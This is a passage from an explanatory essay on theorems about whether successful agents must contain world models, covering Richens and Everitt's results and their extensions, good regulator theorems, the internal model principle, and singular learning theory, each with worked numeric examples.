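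This is logically sound, but such an agent may be hard to find. An owner who observes nothing and learns nothing about q has to make the same choice every time. Always carrying the umbrella loses 0.1 when the weather takes its natural course, and never carrying it loses 0.7 when rain is certain, so neither policy keeps regret below 0.02. The agent is in the same position in many of the proof's questions, where it can't see anything it normally observes. To do well, it needs some other way to learn about the change. Richens and Everitt's definition of a policy oracle allows the agent to receive data from the changed world before it settles on a policy.

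### Later theorems

A reader of Dalcy's June note thought one could drop the assumption that the decision doesn't affect the other causes of utility, if one gave up on recovering variables downstream of the decision. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a self-driving car that affects the traffic around it. The algorithm sketched earlier in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) recovers more than the reader expected, omitting only the probability tables of the decision's direct effects. In some environments with several agents, a single robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for the others. The proof still relies on an optimal policy oracle, and whoever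 questions the agent must still know the utility function.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) kept the environment the same and changed the agent's goals. At each step, the agent sees the full state of its environment and chooses an action, and the state then changes with fixed probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so it doesn't have to be optimal.

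An agent's response to goals can reveal probabilities. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door, and the agent must pull it 100 times. The agent can succeed either by opening the door at most k times or by opening it more than k times, and it must show with its first action which of these it is aiming for. If each pull opens the door with probability 0.3, an optimal agent aims for "more than k" when k is 29 or less, and for "at most k" when k is 30 or more. The questioner can therefore estimate the probability from the value of k at which the agent changes its choice.

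For an agent that can handle goals with up to n subgoals, the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07 for an optimal agent and 0.1 for one that succeeds only half as often as it could. Longer goals can make up for frequent failures. But the behavior of an agent that cares only about the next step reveals nothing definite about any of the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal.

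In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n.

This version avoids much of Dalcy's objection to the policy oracle, because telling an agent its goal is more natural than telling it about a hidden change in the world. But the recovered model contains less causal information. An agent can pursue any goal in an unchanged world if it knows how each action changes the probabilities of the next state. When two variables change together within a state, those probabilities are usually consistent with either one causing the other. To cope with a jammed barometer, the agent would also have to know that the needle does not cause the rain.

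*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomize and to environments the agent only partly observes. For randomizing agents, the proof requires δ below one half. The paper also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

All these theorems still work by querying the agent from outside. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They set out to recover how the environment works, not to find the model from which the agent generates its actions.

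## What it would take to prove something about an agent's internals

On 18 October 2024, two months before the long posts on Richens and Everitt, Dalcy posted a note, labeled "literal shower thoughts", about what kind of proof could establish something about an agent's internal structure. The coherence arguments and the causal good regulator theorem do not, because they represent the agent as a single node with no parts. Dalcy proposed describing the agent in more mathematical detail at the start, then proving something about those details. Their main example came from a line of theorems about regulators.

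### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps some outcome steady while its surroundings vary, as a heating system does with the temperature of a house. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. The system is in some state S, the regulator gives a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of Z, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

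Suppose that on cold days a regulator sometimes picks a heater setting that leaves the house at 20 degrees and sometimes one that leaves it at 22, and 20 is the more common temperature overall. Always picking the 20-degree setting on cold days would make the temperature more predictable. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes settings that lead to different temperatures in the same state. If two settings lead to the same temperature, alternating between them adds needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state, which is all "model" means in the theorem. One LessWrong reader complained that this hardly counts as regulation, since entropy is just as low in a house that is always at 50 degrees.

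Wentworth thought the paper had "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he pointed out that the proof lets the regulator see S directly, so a regulator that merely copies its input to its output counts as a model. He first repaired this by giving the regulator an observation X from which it could work out S. The simplest optimal response still depends only on S, so the regulator acts as if it had worked out S and then ignored X, but it need not actually do this. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result further and concludes that none of the three versions establishes anything about structure.

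### A regulator with a memory

Wentworth's next version, which readers call the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, gives the regulator a memory. The regulator receives some data X, stores something about it, and loses access to the rest. Later it receives a second piece of information that determines its task. It must then respond based only on the task and its memory.

Suppose a fair coin lies hidden under a cup. Two instruments each report which side is up, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. If both report heads, the probability of heads is

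0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

If both report tails, the probability of heads is about 0.06. If they disagree, it is 0.5, whichever of them reported heads. The regulator will later be offered a ticket that pays $1 if the coin shows heads, at a price it does not know yet. At 25 cents it should buy unless both instruments reported tails. At 75 cents it should buy only if both reported heads. To be ready for either price, it has to remember whether the instruments both reported heads, both reported tails, or disagreed. It does not have to record which instrument reported heads, and it won't if it has to minimize storage. Storing both readings takes at least 1.90 bits on average, while the three-way summary takes 1.58.

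Wentworth proved that in general such a memory must match the posterior, the probability of each possible state given the data, one to one. His proof requires the regulator to maximize expected utility while storing as little as it can. The tasks must also be varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task calls for different responses. If the ticket always cost 25 cents, this last condition would fail, and the memory could merge "disagreement" with "two heads".

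Dalcy's October note makes two mistakes here, neither of which affects Dalcy's argument. It describes the regulator as minimizing entropy, but Wentworth's proof uses expected utility, and Wentworth was unsure whether even a simpler result for regulators with imperfect knowledge would hold for entropy. The note also calls the stored function a likelihood, the probability of the data given each state, but its formula is the posterior, as in Wentworth's proof.

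In June, Dalcy criticized the same theorem for treating the regulator as a black box. The theorem had not changed by October, but Dalcy now counted the memory as part of the regulator. All the information the regulator has about X when it acts must pass through the memory, so the theorem establishes what information the memory contains. It also establishes that the regulator uses this information, because different posteriors require different responses on some task.

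This is a structural conclusion, though a weak one. The memory in the coin example can be a switch with positions A, B and C, and the numbers 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94 need not appear anywhere. The rest of the regulator can be a table that lists whether to buy for each position and price. Wentworth did not specify the encoding, and he had to assume both the memory and the pressure to keep it small.

Wentworth's proof covers only optimal regulators. Aran Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves related results for agents whose regret is merely low on average, by reducing predictions to bets. To illustrate with the coin, suppose a memory merges "two tails" with "disagreement", and the ticket costs 25 cents. If the regulator buys in both cases, it overpays by 19 cents whenever both instruments reported tails, which happens 34% of the time, for an average loss of 6.5 cents. If it declines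 in both cases, it gives up an expected 25 cents whenever the instruments disagree, for an average loss of 8 cents. A regulator that loses less than 6.5 cents on average must therefore distinguish the two cases at least some of the time. The information is again present and used, but it can take any form, and without pressure to save space the memory may hold much else.

### Controllers and observers

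Control theory has an older result with a stronger conclusion. Suppose the air outside a house is at 5 degrees, each kilowatt of heating keeps the house 5 degrees warmer than the outside air, and the owner wants 20 degrees. A controller that supplies one kilowatt for every degree of shortfall settles at 17.5 degrees, because the 2.5-degree shortfall calls for the 2.5 kilowatts that maintain it. A second controller keeps raising its output while the house is too cold and lowering it while the house is too warm, so it can settle only at 20 degrees, with a stored output of 3 kilowatts. If the outside air drops to −1 degree, the stored output rises to 4.2 kilowatts.

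When the error is zero, the stored value stays constant, like a steady outdoor temperature. To cancel a daily cycle of warm and cold, the controller would need a part that oscillates with a period of one day. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the general version, the internal model principle, in the 1970s. In a linear system, a feedback controller that removes such errors completely, even if the properties of the house change slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

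The copy drives the heater, so the controller both contains and uses it. But the proof assumes a controller of a particular mathematical form, with an internal state that responds to the error, which rules out a lookup table. The required model may also be as simple as "the weather stays as it is".

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, wanted a theorem that covers far more systems, including the many simple lifelike systems built by artificial life researchers that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them in response to its senses. The theorem holds even for systems with no apparent model because these beliefs may be trivial. Since the observer supplies the interpretation, the theorem does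 not show that any part of the agent stores or uses a belief. Dalcy's argument would lead us to expect that a theorem covering more systems would establish less about their internal structure.

### An agent with many nodes

Dalcy's own proposal, which they called a five-minute attempt, replaces the single decision node in Richens and Everitt's theorem with a causal graph. Some of its nodes are inputs and some are outputs, and nobody knows in advance how the rest are connected. Dalcy conjectured that if the agent has low regret, its graph must be a simplified version of the world's graph. The match should be closest around the inputs, the outputs and the variables that determine utility, and rougher further away.

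For the umbrella owner, this might mean that one internal state represents air pressure and another represents rain, and that the first affects the second as pressure affects rain. An experimenter could test this by changing the pressure state and checking whether the rain state changed to match, and whether the owner then reached for the umbrella. No series of questions about the owner's choices could establish that the internal states are related in this way.

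The conjecture cannot hold for every agent with low regret, because a large enough lookup table has low regret. A table's graph runs from the inputs to the matching row, then to the output, and nothing in between has to correspond to pressure or rain. So the conjecture also needs a condition that penalizes or rules out large tables, such as a limit on the number of nodes.

In a note of 2 October, Dalcy had already considered how the error of an approximate match varies with the number of nodes. Selection should push down the curve of error against number of nodes, but a low curve would be evidence only of resemblance. An owner might have an excellent model of the weather that had no influence on what they did with the umbrella, and the match would be just as close.

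### Short programs and good predictions

In reply to the October note, Altair said that programs already supply the structure Dalcy was asking for, since a program specifies how to get from input to output. Programs are also strings of bits, so one can limit their length and compare that limit with the space a machine learning model takes up on a hard drive.

Altair also suggested a way to measure how agent-like a program is. It starts with a reference program A that maximizes utility in the most straightforward way. If another program can be described as A with some changes, the length of those changes in bits is an upper limit on its distance from A. Almost no programs of a given length behave anything like A, so one that does, and is only slightly longer than A, is probably a modified version of A. Altair admitted that this argument needed about 200 pages of clarification.

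In a separate reply, he proposed proving behavior and structure in two nearly independent steps. The first step is to prove a theorem about the system's behavior. The second is to assume what kind of thing the system is, such as a program or a Markov chain, and derive its structure from the theorem and the assumption together. Each kind of thing has a natural measure of simplicity, the length of its description, and simple examples are exponentially rare. For example, there are about a thousand times as many strings of 1,010 bits as of 1,000 bits.

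This count alone favors long programs, since there are many more of them. Altair's argument works only if selection limits length or gives shorter programs a large enough advantage to outweigh their small number. As he noted, one must also rule out unrelated programs that are about as short as the agent and behave the same way. Flint's rewritten agent, which mixes modelling with planning, is an obvious candidate. It takes more computation than the original, but its program need not be much longer, so a limit on running time might exclude it where a limit on length would not.

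Another commenter thought that computational mechanics, a theory of how much of a process's past is needed to predict its future, already had an answer. In a stream of digits where a 0 comes after every 1 and a fair coin toss decides what comes after every 0, an optimal predictor only needs to know whether the last digit was a 1. For more complicated processes, the predictor has to keep track of how likely each hidden state is. According to the commenter, a system that earns its reward by prediction and predicts optimally must contain these probabilities and use them.

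The system must respond differently to pasts with different futures. But a table with a row for every possible past also does this, and it satisfies the claim only if "contain" means that someone could sort its rows into the right groups. The commenter added that nobody had yet worked out the version for agents that both predict and act on their surroundings.

One participant in the discussion favored adding assumptions, having met people who assumed too little and then concluded that something was impossible. Such people might ask how an agent could store a utility function over all possible worlds, or cite the theorem that no method can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Another participant objected that adding assumptions never invalidates a proof, including a proof of impossibility. Both have a point. The theorem about stopping remains true when someone considers only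 programs with a fixed time limit, but it doesn't apply to them, because one can simply run each program until its limit. The participants agreed that finding the right assumptions is difficult, and one warned that it is easy to oversimplify a problem until the result is useless.

### Singular learning theory

Dalcy's other example of a structural result was singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how well statistical models learn. It describes a model by both its outputs and its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A neural network's parameters can always be varied in some directions without changing what the network does, as the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). For example, in a common type of network, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves the output unchanged. Other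 directions have this property only at particular parameter settings. A setting with such directions is called degenerate.

Degeneracy matters because it affects how many settings fit the data well. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose error is within ε of the lowest possible. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient. In an ordinary model with d parameters and a single best setting, λ is d/2. Now consider the model y = abx, with parameters a and b, when the true slope is 1. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = ½ fit equally well, as does every other point on the curve ab = 1. The settings with an error (ab − 1)² below 0.0001 form a strip along this curve, with a width proportional to 0.01. If a = b = 1 were the only good setting, they would form a small disc with an area proportional to 0.0001. So λ is ½ for this model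 instead of 1.

A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and updates it as data arrive. If two regions fit the data equally well, nearly all the belief ends up in the one with the lower λ, given enough data. Dalcy restated this as a selection theorem in a very broad sense, with systems selected for low error being likely to have degenerate parameters. This result describes something inside the system, unlike the coherence arguments.

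Dalcy added that degeneracy implies further properties such as modularity, but that needs a separate argument, because the model y = abx is degenerate and has nothing one would call a module. Also, developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters a little to reduce the error, not by Bayesian updating. Dalcy acknowledged that theory had not yet justified the step from Bayesian updating to gradient descent.

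Experiments on small language models provide some support. Timaeus, a research group that applies the theory to AI safety, reports in *Timaeus in 2024* that estimates of the learning coefficient reveal links between patterns in the training text (such as matching brackets), the stages of training, and the trained model's components. The group had not established whether its methods would work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

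### Symmetry in the data

In 2025 Dalcy returned to the subject with a note on how the data themselves can make parameters degenerate. A model of wind directions can illustrate the idea. It has two parameters, a prevailing direction φ and a strength a, and gives the wind direction x a probability proportional to

exp(a cos(x − φ)).

The data determine φ when the wind has a prevailing direction. If it blows equally often from every side, this symmetry makes the best strength zero. The parameters then have a free direction, because φ can take any value without affecting the predictions.

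Dalcy's general argument starts with a model that fits symmetric data perfectly. Such a model must make the same predictions after someone rotates the data, so any parameter change with the same effect as rotating the data also leaves the predictions unchanged. Dalcy compares this to a person whose visual cortex shifts every color slightly. The person would make the same judgments if the colors of the world shifted instead.

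The note's toy model does not support this. It is an exponential model with a fixed list of features. For the wind, that would mean replacing φ and a with an eastward pull and a northward pull. Evenly spread winds then correspond to a single setting, with both pulls at zero, and rotation leaves that setting unchanged. With fixed features, a free direction exists only if some features are redundant, and then it exists whatever the data are like. Still, the two wind models support the case for looking at parameters. They can represent exactly the same distributions, so no theorem about behavior could distinguish them, yet only the one with φ is degenerate when the winds are evenly spread.

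Dalcy also found the toy model unrealistic because its features respect the symmetry at every parameter setting. In a more realistic model that also learns its features, only some of the best settings would have features that respect the symmetry. Dalcy argued that these symmetric settings have a lower upper bound on λ, so a Bayesian learner would strongly favor them. A lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower λ, but if the prediction is right, it would help explain why training gives networks internal symmetries that reflect their data.

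Dalcy spent part of that autumn working through textbooks on smooth manifolds, topology, algebraic geometry and representation theory, partly to prepare for work on alignment. A later note discusses homology, a way of describing the holes in a space, and why mathematicians should find it natural. The work closest to the October question is *Programs as Singularities*, a paper from Murfet's research that Dalcy's study notes mention several times. It places ordinary programs in a larger space that also contains "almost programs", so the geometry around a program can be studied like the geometry around a network's parameters. Murfet considers this the conceptual foundation of Timaeus's approach to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. He has written that its role in describing the structure of agents is only starting to show, and he cited Dalcy's recent notes as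 an example.
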